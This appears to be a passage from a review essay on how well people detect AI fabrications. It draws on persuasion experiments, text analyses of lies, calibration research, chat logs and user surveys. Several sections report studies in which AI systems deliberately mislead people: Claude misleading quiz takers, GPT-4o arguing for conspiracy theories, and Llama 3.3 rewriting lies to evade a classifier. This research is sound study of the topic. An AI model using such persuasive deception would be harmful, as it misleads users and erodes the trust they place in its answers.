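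Over the ten questions, quiz takers became harder for Claude to mislead but stayed about as willing to follow its correct advice. Truth-default theory and Street's theory make different predictions about whether this wariness lasts, but a ten-question quiz is too short to test those predictions.

Part of Claude's advantage may have been its style. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and used absolute words such as "completely" and "totally" more often. People complied more with persuaders who used such words, but the researchers counted the words without varying them experimentally.

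Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied the effect of adding explanations to an AI system's verdicts. Each of 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from the AI system, and could then revise the rating. Some received only a verdict, "this is true" or "this is false". Others also received an explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was wrong, which the researchers disclosed only at the end.

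A wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a misleading explanation added another 0.32. Misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers suggest novelty and emotional content as possible reasons. A simpler reason may be that when someone already rates a headline correctly, honest feedback can change the rating only a little, while misleading feedback can change it a lot.

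In MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants had to judge whether headlines were true, so they were not in a truth-default state about the headlines. Nobody asked them to judge the AI, and the study measured changes in belief, not whether people noticed they were being misled. Explanations that didn't logically support the AI's verdict had less influence, which suggests that incoherence gave some readers a reason to doubt. Higher scores on a cognitive reflection test did not reliably protect participants, perhaps because the reasoning that solves a puzzle can't establish whether a news event took place. People confident in their own knowledge were in some cases more influenced by misleading reasoning.

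An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), had 1,192 participants because it included a second group who judged trivia. One of its examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement. It labels an explanation that the box has a matte black coating as honest, and one that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are actually bright orange. The researchers checked every explanation but apparently missed that GPT-3 had invented the detail about the paint. The main results of the later version don't depend on this item.

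In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o. The model argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the others. The first of three experiments used a version without the usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.7 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version had very similar effects.

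Costello and colleagues measured participants' beliefs and their opinions of the AI, which are only indirect evidence of whether they noticed the deception. If many participants had noticed, they should have thought less of the model. But participants rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), and rated the two sides as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and rose more among people the model had just misled.

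Afterwards, the researchers told the misled participants what had happened, and a second conversation corrected the specific false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. People usually discover lies in a similar way, through information from someone else, but these participants received the correction within minutes, and it reached all of them.

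Checking individual facts would have exposed only part of the deception. In the first experiment, an automated fact-checker rated about 20% of the conspiracy-promoting model's claims as clearly inaccurate, and the model often misled people by selecting and arranging true claims. When the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracies still raised belief by 4.8 points.

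### Automation bias

Long before chatbots, researchers found that people rely too heavily on automated decision aids, such as cockpit warning systems, a tendency they call automation bias. It leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, for example by shutting down an engine because of a fire warning when the other instruments look normal. They make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Using a fabricated fact is usually an error of commission, although users often have no contrary evidence available.

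Research on decision aids may be a closer match for AI fabrications than research on lies, since a decision aid has no intent to deceive. Marcoccia and colleagues cite two of its main findings. People examine an aid's output less as their trust in it grows, and they follow its wrong advice less often when they are accountable for accuracy. Payment had a similar effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, but they didn't record whether participants looked anything up, so it is unclear whether paid participants checked more or relied on their own judgement.

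Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias is too narrow a term for what their participants did. They propose the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person stops reasoning and adopts the AI's answer as their own, and contrast it with "offloading", when the person uses the AI but keeps thinking. When participants in the three studies consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. They rejected the answer and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, which counts as offloading, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the other 7% of the time.

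These categories depend only on the final answer. A participant who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, got 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered. The term "error of commission" describes the same behaviour without implying what the person was thinking.

Interviews and surveys give some evidence of how surrender feels to users. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating what AI produced and relied on it more as a result. One student gave AI the most control over the parts of a project they knew least about, could then no longer tell whether it was "on the right track", and never got the program to work as intended. Another called AI an "intelligent gaslighter", so at least some users keep relying on a system they openly distrust.

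### Belief, effort or reasonable deference

People might follow a wrong answer because they never consider that it could be false. They might have doubts but not want to make the effort to check. Or they might reasonably think the AI is more likely to be right than they are. All three explanations can apply to the same person at different times, and most of the experiments recorded only which answer people gave.

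Offering money can test whether people skip checks to save effort, because it gives them more reason to check without revealing how accurate the AI is. In the film experiments, payment made people somewhat more accurate, so saving effort probably explains part of the behaviour. Most of the effect of AI on "I don't know" answers remained, although larger sums might reduce it further. People who knowingly skip a check should also be less sure of their answers, but confidence rose sharply when AI was available.

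High confidence in a chatbot's answers fits unquestioned belief and reasonable deference equally well, because someone with good grounds to think a chatbot is usually right should be confident in its answers. Shaw and Nave's unpaid participants rejected wrong answers only slightly more often than correct ones, which also fits unquestioned belief. Feedback doesn't separate the two explanations either, because it both triggers doubt and gives people a better estimate of the chatbot's accuracy.

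Other results suggest that deferring to a chatbot can be reasonable. People who were worse at reasoning tended to follow the chatbot more, and they had more to gain from it. Quiz takers followed Claude less after recognising its wrong advice. Even in Shaw and Nave's experiments, most groups solved more puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than they did alone, as the table shows. Only the participants who received payment and feedback gained nothing, because they could solve 64% of the puzzles by themselves.

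The AI in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments was almost always wrong, so they argue that participants can't have been deferring sensibly. But the participants had no way of knowing that it was usually wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they were often right on all but the hardest question. Someone used to such models had good reason to expect a correct answer. Giving up an answer one already knows looks less sensible, but the experiments can't show how often participants did this knowingly.

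Reasonable deference therefore explains much of the behaviour, and saving effort explains some of it. Nearly all the results are compatible with unquestioned belief, but none of these experiments demonstrates it. A better test would have people write down their thoughts while they use a chatbot, as Clare and Levine did with statements made by humans. The results would support truth-default theory if hardly anyone mentioned the possibility of an error, and deference if many wrote that the chatbot probably knew better than they did.

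The main objection to these experiments is that their chatbots were wrong half the time or nearly always, unlike the ones people normally use. Suppose a chatbot gives 95 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and users treat them as Shaw and Nave's participants did in Study 1. They would reject about seven correct answers and only one wrong one. With payment and feedback, they would still reject about seven correct answers, but two wrong ones. In both cases they would do better to accept everything, unless missing an error does several times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer.

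This objection is a good reason not to call the participants irrational, but it isn't evidence that people catch more errors in ordinary use. Participants in the first two studies received no feedback, so they probably treated the chatbot much like any other. If the research on decision aids applies here, people who have received hundreds of correct answers from a chatbot will examine the next one even less closely than these participants did. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether AI suppresses "I don't know" answers as strongly when its advice is usually right.

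## Text analyses: whether fabricated passages read differently

In the experiments, readers who had nothing to compare an AI answer with missed most of the fabrications. They may have overlooked signs in the wording, or there may have been none. Comparing true and false passages by the same model would test this most directly, but few researchers have done so. Many more have compared human lies with honest statements, or machine text with human text. Those comparisons provide only indirect evidence, because fabrications differ from lies and machines also write true sentences.

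### Lies without linguistic traces

Written lies may differ from honest statements for several reasons. Making things up takes effort, so liars may write shorter and simpler sentences. They may use "I" less often to distance themselves from what they say. They also have to invent details of how things looked and sounded, which someone describing a real event can remember.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tested such signs on texts that separated the intent to deceive from factual falsehood. Someone who wrongly believes that camels store water in their humps, and argues that they do, is mistaken but honest. Someone who knows that the humps contain fat and makes the same argument is lying. So is someone who believes the humps contain water but argues that they contain fat, even though that claim is true.

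In the first part of the DEFABEL text collection, German speakers argued for a statement they were given and then reported whether they believed it. Arguing for something can change a person's mind, so for the later parts, in German and English, participants first chose from ten statements the one they believed most strongly and explained why. They then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum.

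In a study of 2,803 texts, none of the linguistic features measured had a statistically significant correlation with lying. Several kinds of software trained to find the lies did about as well as random guessing. Language models given detailed instructions and examples did hardly any better.

Software did much better on some older collections. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, cite a meta-analysis of 3,653 trained classifiers that were right 74.4% of the time on average. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that much of this success comes from quirks in how researchers collected each set of texts. In their comparison, a measure of how authentic a text sounds was associated with honesty in two collections of opinions, but with deception in a collection of one-sentence claims and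 another of personal plans. Software trained on one collection may be able to use such a measure, but a reader has no way of knowing whether sounding authentic suggests honesty or deception in a given text.

DEFABEL resembles chatbot answers more than most lie-detection material does, because its texts are short explanations of general facts rather than alibis or memories. But the writers had little to lose, and the labels record whether they believed their argument, not whether it was correct. The study therefore shows that an intent to deceive doesn't always leave a measurable trace in such writing, but it doesn't show that false explanations read like true ones.

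### Reviews of hotels the writer never visited

Some researchers have compared human lies with machine text about experiences no machine could have had. In *I Slept Like a Baby*, Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023) compared 400 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels with 400 by people who had not stayed there and 400 by ChatGPT. The title comes from a review in which ChatGPT praised the comfortable bed.

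The researchers used software to estimate 13 traits of each review's apparent author, such as age, personality and empathy. Honest and dishonest human reviewers differed significantly in only one of these, empathy. ChatGPT's reviews differed from both groups' and varied less from one another. A classifier using the 13 traits distinguished them from human reviews with an AUC of up to 0.966. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen ChatGPT review as more likely to be ChatGPT's than a randomly chosen human review, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

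Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea (2024), in *MAiDE-up*, extended the comparison to ten languages, using 10,000 real reviews from Booking.com and 10,000 written by GPT-4. In most languages, GPT-4's reviews had a higher share of adjectives, were longer and were harder to read. In German, the real reviews had more adjectives.

Every machine review in both studies was false, so the classifiers may have learned only how ChatGPT and GPT-4 write. Without truthful machine reviews for comparison, the studies can't show whether these differences are signs of falsehood. Researchers could test this by having a model write some reviews from a real guest's notes and invent others. If both sets had the same style, the style would indicate that a model wrote the review, but not whether the review was true.

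People may not notice such differences anyway. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), participants told real product reviews from machine-written ones with 50.8% accuracy. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and too ready to believe negative ones, so they judged partly by a review's tone, which anyone producing fake reviews can easily change.

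### How a model makes a lie look true

Pfründer and colleagues studied what people and a language model change in a story to make it seem more or less truthful. They trained a classifier to distinguish real personal stories from imagined ones, and it was correct 78% of the time. Human participants and Llama 3.3 then rewrote stories to make true ones look like lies and imagined ones look true. They had to preserve the meaning and could make up to ten attempts, seeing the classifier's label after each.

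| Successful rewrites | Lies made to look true | Truths made to look like lies |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

To make a lie look true, people used fewer words about thinking and more of the sensory and contextual details that real memories tend to contain. They did the reverse to make a truth look false. Llama 3.3 made the text seem more truthful in both cases. In one example, it turned a chatty account of breakfast with a niece into a smooth summary that ended with "lasting memories", and the classifier's confidence that the story was a lie fell from 84% to 50%.

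Even when the researchers asked Llama 3.3 only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, the classifier judged 35.4% of the lies to be true after a single rewrite. Part of this effect may be statistical, because the researchers had selected stories about which the classifier was at least 80% confident, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme when something is measured again. Asking the model to make a lie sound true raised the figure to 53.8% on the first attempt, so it could also make lies more convincing to the classifier when instructed to.

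The experiment tested one classifier and no human readers, but it gives a reason to doubt that people could use cues from human lies to detect false chatbot answers. If a model's normal style already contains the features associated with honesty in human stories, those features will appear in its false passages as well as its true ones.

### True and false answers by the same model

Two older studies come closer to testing whether fabricated passages read differently. *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response* (2023) used software to sort GPT-3's answers into truthful and untruthful ones based on 220 features of style. The software was right 75.6% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and 72% of the time on OpenBookQA, a science test.

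These results suggest that GPT-3's false answers differed somewhat in style from its true ones, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were false. If three-quarters were, software that called every answer false would also be right 75% of the time. GPT-3 is several generations old, and a person could not apply a statistical pattern across 220 features while reading.

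*Confabulation* (2024) reports that, in three collections of dialogue, responses labelled as hallucinations were on average more story-like than truthful ones. Some of the responses were written by people, and others came from models as old as GPT-2, so it's unclear whether the pattern holds for current chatbots. If it does, readers who find vivid, well-told answers more convincing would trust the wrong answers slightly more often.

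### Confidence, hedging and length

A more practical approach is to measure how well readers can judge an answer from its accompanying explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and the researchers told those judging short answers not to look anything up.

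They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The table shows how well each measure separated correct answers from wrong ones, as an AUC.

| Answers | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
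|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance at identifying fabricated passages, about as well as people do with human lies. Bond and DePaulo found that ratings of truths and lies differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.61 if the ratings follow a normal distribution.

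On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Their doubts were partly justified, since the model did worse than usual on these questions, but they usually had no better answer.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. Some explanations began with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose and fell with this **hedging**. The researchers had assigned the phrases without regard to whether the answer was right, so they were no guide to accuracy in this experiment.

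To estimate the effect of honest hedging, the researchers then kept only the ratings for which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Readers did not choose more correct answers themselves, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. People who know which answers are doubtful can look those up, but the participants were not able to.

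Models do not necessarily hedge at the right moments by themselves. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared the internal confidence of 23 open models with the confidence they expressed in words or percentages. It measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On multiple-choice questions, this error was smallest for internal confidence, larger for hedging phrases and largest for stated percentages.

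Without answer options to choose from, the models were very poorly calibrated. Their hedging phrases were off by 49 percentage points and their internal confidence by 54. Terranova and colleagues tested only a few modest-sized models this way, and larger models were better calibrated in their main experiment. The leading models are probably better, as Gemini 4 Argon's well-timed refusals suggest, but readers can't assume that any particular chatbot's "probably" is informative.

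People also understand the same phrase about confidence differently. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence each phrase might express. English speakers gave ranges about 23 percentage points wide on average. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than most others for phrases meant to express very low confidence, and Japanese speakers gave lower values for phrases meant to express high confidence. A model that hedged accurately in one language could therefore still mislead readers in another.

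A **confident tone** is as unreliable a cue as hedging. Readers put more trust in answers that began with "I am sure", and people in the quiz experiment complied more with persuaders who used absolute words.

Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than responses that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and about 9 words. Longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest responses). People who didn't know the subject couldn't use the extra material to judge the answer.

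### Fluency and consistency

Before modern language models, fluency could be a useful cue to accuracy. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that older systems often produced nonsense, which made their errors easy to see. Clumsy text from a modern model might still suggest a problem, but smooth text is almost no evidence of accuracy. Readers probably trust smooth text somewhat more anyway, since people tend to disbelieve human speakers who seem incompetent.

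A contradiction shows that a passage contains an error, but internal consistency doesn't show that the passage is true, because a false story can be perfectly consistent. The error may also lie outside the final answer. One question that Steyvers and colleagues used asks what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity. Told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 wrongly wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, then correctly concluded that they would have the same velocity.

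Consistency between separate answers is more informative. Terranova and colleagues put each multiple-choice question to a model ten times and counted how often it gave its most frequent answer. This count was the second-best guide to accuracy overall, after internal confidence. Users could repeat a question in new conversations, but looking the fact up may take less time.

### Why detail is a weak cue but easy to check

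The detail rule and the verifiability approach can work on people because adding detail takes effort and makes a liar more likely to be caught. Neither deterrent applies to a language model. Its training on reference lists makes it likely to produce a complete reference, whether or not the article exists.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes:

odds of truth after seeing detail = odds before × P(detail | true) / P(detail | false).

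Suppose that 90 of 100 claims made by people are true, and that people include checkable details in 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Then 54 true claims and 3 false ones have details, so about 5% of detailed claims are false, compared with 10% of all claims. Now suppose that 10 of 100 references from a chatbot are invented, and that the chatbot gives full details for 95% of both the real and the invented ones. Because the two rates are equal, a detailed reference still has a 10% chance of being invented.

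The same details are very useful, but only to someone who looks them up. In a hypothetical example, a library search finds 98% of the real articles and wrongly appears to find 2% of the invented ones. About 84% of the references it fails to find are then invented, compared with about one in 440 of those it finds. The contrast doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Even when the search finds an article, the reader still has to check whether it supports the claim.

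The figure of 28.0 million Btu for a ton of coke is also easy to disprove because it is precise. An answer of "roughly 20 to 30" would be harder to disprove but less useful. Readers therefore have reason to prefer precise answers, which they can check, but not to believe them more because they are precise.

Readers seem likely to treat detail as a sign of truth, as people do when they judge human lies. Language models can make a related mistake when they judge authorship. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models classify texts as human or machine-written and explain why. When the models misclassified machine text as human, their explanations often cited its specific details.

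### Uncertainty inside the model

As a model writes, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words contain some evidence of fabrication that the text doesn't show. When it reaches the number in the sentence about coke, it might give 24.8 a probability of 90%, or spread the probability over 24.8, 26.2, 28.0 and many other figures. The user sees only one number in both cases, but a program with access to the probabilities could flag the second.

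In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained software to use such signals in six models. The software recorded the probability of the most likely token at each step and how often that probability fell below 10%. It also measured how the model's internal activity changed from one layer of the network to the next, and which earlier words each layer drew on. A small classifier then learned which patterns went with false answers.

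When the researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same set of questions, its average AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.83, depending on the model and the questions. It did worse when they trained it on English answers and tested it on Arabic ones, or the other way round. The best results are well above the 0.59 or 0.60 that readers achieved from explanations alone, but even a classifier with an AUC of 0.83 would miss many fabrications or raise many false alarms.

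Uncertainty about the next token also differs from uncertainty about a fact. A model may give "about" and "roughly" similar probabilities even when it gets the figure right, and it may give a popular misconception a very high probability. Terranova and colleagues think this is why token probabilities did so poorly on their open questions, where the probabilities partly reflected how fluent the wording was.

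Developers can use these signals to decide when a model should search, hedge or decline to answer. Users generally can't see them, and many companies don't release them to outside programmers. If the text doesn't express the model's uncertainty, even a careful reader can't detect it.

### Recognising AI writing is a different skill

Some people have become very good at recognizing machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave people a mix of human and AI-written articles. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles, but also about 52% of the human ones. Their confidence in these verdicts still averaged 4 out of 5.

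Five people who often used AI for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles as AI-written, and only about 4% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, even though some came from a model instructed to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. But one of the five missed almost all the articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro, mistaking their contractions and slang for signs of a human author.

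The experienced users in Russell and colleagues' study mostly noticed word choice, such as "testament" and "crucial", and predictable sentence patterns. A model uses the same words and patterns in its true sentences, so readers can't use them to tell which sentences are false. The study did not examine factual accuracy, and accuracy did not appear to be an important cue for the participants.

Software can recognise newer AI writing too. Yuan and colleagues found that the best of their 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, correctly identified the author 99.2% of the time, including for texts by other models released in 2026. The best result for detecting false answers from internal signals was an AUC of 0.83. These figures measure different things on different models, but they fit the idea that a model's style is much easier to recognise than its errors.

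When a text claims personal experience, knowing that a machine wrote it is enough to show that the claim is false. A machine can't have slept well in a Chicago hotel, so a reader who recognises machine-written style can reject that claim without contacting the hotel.

Invented people and quotations may be another partial exception. The experienced readers mentioned quotations in 22% of their explanations, noting for instance that every expert in an article sounded like the rest of the text. One of them noticed the names that models often use for people. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. A reader who knows these patterns has some reason to doubt that such a person exists. But o1-Pro tended to use the names of real people, and a chatbot that paraphrases or translates a genuine quotation can make it sound like its own writing. Readers still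 have to look for the original to find out whether a quotation is genuine.

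## Conversation logs and surveys of users

Users can seldom recognize a fabrication from its wording, so catching one depends largely on how often they look things up. Experiments show how people treat a few prepared answers, but not how often they check the answers they need for their own work. Chat logs and browsing records capture some of these checks, and surveys record what users remember noticing.

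### Checks that appear in the chat

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, which develops Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each from one week in January 2026. A version of Claude recorded which of 11 behaviours the user showed in each conversation. Anthropic regards all 11 as signs of skilled use.

Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations and questioned reasoning that didn't hold up in 15.8%. They noticed that Claude might be missing some context in 20.3%, and refined a request or built on an earlier reply in 85.7%.

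Each conversation counts once, however many claims it contains, so users probably checked a much smaller share of the individual claims. But many conversations, such as those about polishing a letter, may contain no claim worth checking. The 8.7% also doesn't measure how often users catch errors, because Anthropic didn't record which of Claude's answers were wrong.

Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool, in about one in eight conversations. Users gave more instructions in these conversations but evaluated the results less.

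| Share of conversations in which the user… | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| clarified the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| questioned the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| identified missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |

Fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common in conversations with an artifact, a relative drop of about 40%. Questioning was 3.1 points less common, a relative drop of about 20%. The sample included 1,209 artifact conversations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic suggests that people may see less need to question something that looks finished, or that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the layout of an app. Users may also test the result elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

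The biggest gap in the data set is checking done outside the chat. Users who search in another tab, open a reference book or compare an answer with their own knowledge leave no trace in the chat unless they mention it. The true rate of checking must therefore be higher than 8.7%, but nobody can tell from the logs how much higher.

The choice of conversations probably has the opposite effect. The sample excludes people who ask one question, take the answer and leave, and they make no visible checks. Anthropic also suspects that its users are mostly early adopters who are comfortable with AI. The company found similar results on every day of the week and in six languages, but a classifier that made the same mistakes every day would also produce similar results.

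Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation because users who refined their requests were more likely to question Claude's reasoning than those who didn't (17.9% against 3.2%). Some of that difference may come from how the company counted, since longer conversations offer more chances to question something, and questioning an answer is itself a way of refining a request.

### Whether users object to errors

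To measure how often users object to errors, researchers need real conversations in which someone has identified the errors. AuthenHallu, a test set that Ren and colleagues built from conversations in 2023, meets that requirement. Of its 400 conversations, 163 (40.8%) contained at least one hallucination, defined broadly to include replies that miss the request. The rate was 60% both for questions about mathematics and numbers and for questions about dates and calendars.

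Each conversation has two replies. The 163 affected conversations contain 251 faulty replies, so both replies were faulty in 88 of these conversations. If errors had been spread at random, this would have happened in only about 39. Errors probably cluster because some topics were harder and some of the 25 models were weaker. When one reply was faulty, the other was also faulty about 70% of the time, so users who noticed one error had good reason to doubt the rest of the conversation.

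The user's second message could show whether they objected to the first reply, but Ren and colleagues labelled only the replies. Extending such work to millions of conversations would require automatic labelling, which did poorly in their tests. The best of six open models found 65% of the hallucinations, and 37% of the replies it flagged contained none. Today's leading models would probably do better.

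*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares how often real users pushed back when an assistant disagreed with their position and when it agreed. A language model judged whether the assistant was right.

| How often real users pushed back | Assistant judged right | Assistant judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Assistant agreed with the user | 7.2% | 12.2% |

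Users objected to fewer than a quarter of the AI's wrong positions, and to almost as large a share of its right ones. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to object when the AI contradicted them, but only about five points more likely when it was wrong. If half of the positions were wrong and every objection counted as a judgement of "false", users would be right about 52% of the time, slightly below the 54% that people average when judging whether someone is lying.

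The figure for wrong agreement is understandably low. The assistant was endorsing a mistake the user had already made, so its reply didn't conflict with what the user believed. Levine expects people to accept false information most readily in this situation.

These results are only suggestive, since the researchers did the analysis after the fact and describe it as exploratory. Users may also doubt a reply without saying so, and a mistaken position isn't necessarily a fabrication. The results also depend on who labels the positions. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 150 of the disagreements, users had objected to 27% of the positions it labeled wrong and 14% of those it labeled right, which is noticeably better than their performance under the other labels. The two sets of labels agreed only moderately.

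Researchers can't solve the problem by having a language model play the user. A simulated user called Luna objected far more often than real people did, to 49% of wrong positions when the assistant disagreed with it and 58% when the assistant agreed.

Counting complaints in chat logs wouldn't work well either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines positive and negative feedback in two large collections of conversations. Users often praised a model for complying with a request it might have been expected to refuse. In the collection that Ren and colleagues used for AuthenHallu, the requests that led to negative feedback were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Some complaints may therefore result from an unclear question rather than a false answer.

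Objections are easier to interpret in programming. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions with AI coding agents, divides pushback into corrections, rejections and reports that something is broken. A user who reports a broken program has usually run it or looked at the result, so the report is evidence of a check made outside the chat. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections from the user, who could see that the animation was still wrong. An invented date in an essay causes no such visible malfunction.

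### How often people open the cited sources

Many AI systems now link to sources, which makes a correspondence check much easier. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the US-based Pew Research Center measured how often people use these links by recording the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview. Participants clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1% of their visits to pages that had one.

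Users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with an overview (26% compared with 16%). Both differences remained when the researchers controlled for search wording and differences between people, but the study can't show that the overviews caused them.

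The 1% figure probably understates clicks on sources somewhat. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links in each overview, and they collected the search pages in April, when some overviews may have cited different sources. Participants could also check an overview by clicking an ordinary result, searching again or going straight to a website they trusted. "Ending the session" is ambiguous too, because it included leaving the browser for as little as five seconds. Still, these problems would have to be very large for clicking on sources to be common.

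People open few sources even when researchers ask them to assess an answer. In Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), 12 undergraduates used nine AI systems to answer questions and evaluated the accuracy of each answer. The researchers did not mention the references. Students interacted with references most when using ChatGPT, where the hover rate was about 22% and the click rate about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references were less accurate.

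These rates come from a tiny sample and are hard to interpret. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the 12% is a share of all references, users opened roughly one per answer, which would be quite diligent. Some questions also needed little checking. A student who has learned why leaves change colour in autumn can judge the answer without opening any references.

Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed 258,935 queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. One of its tools writes reports with citations. Users followed a link to a paper in only about 4–5% of those reports, although researchers might be expected to check sources more than most people. The figure was at least 15% for Asta's paper-finding tool, but opening papers is the purpose of that tool.

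The report-writing tool also lets users click a citation to see the supporting passage without leaving the page, so counting only clicks on links to papers misses some of their checking. The rate of citation clicks rose by 27% between a user's first and fourth query, so some people seem to learn to check as they use the tool.

Clicks may not be a sign of doubt. Users followed links in 5.5% of the Asta reports that a language model rated as good and 3.8% of those it rated as poor. If users clicked mainly out of suspicion, the poor reports should have drawn more clicks. Haddad and colleagues treat a click as a sign that the report was useful. Users gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of reports.

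### What users say alerted them

Surveys can record checks and doubts that conversation logs miss. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used language models. Among those users, 82% knew about hallucinations. When asked whether they had encountered one, 68% said they had, 18% said they had not, and 14% weren't sure. One of the unsure participants wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

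Of those who had met a hallucination, 58% named poor content quality as the sign, while only 5%, or about six people, named intuition or common sense. "Poor quality" can mean different kinds of problem. One participant said that answers were "inconsistent or simply wrong", but readers can see a contradiction in the text, whereas they need knowledge or evidence to recognise a wrong answer. We therefore learn more from this category about what was wrong with the answers than about how people found out.

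Ryser and colleagues recommend that users rely partly on intuition when judging an answer, especially one they can't check. Their survey collected cases in which people believed their intuition had been right, but the researchers didn't test the answers or count the fabrications that had raised no suspicion, so the survey doesn't show that using intuition works.

In the survey, 38% of respondents said they always verified answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. People often checked because a mistake would matter, for instance at work or in a university essay. Others checked when an answer seemed strange, which does not catch plausible fabrications.

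The 38% is hard to reconcile with how rarely checks appear in the logs. Some people check outside the chat, but others probably overstate how careful they are. Ryser and colleagues found that some participants said they always verified answers but then described relying on AI summaries without checking them. They also cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In another survey they cite, by the consulting firm EY, fewer than a third of users checked regularly.

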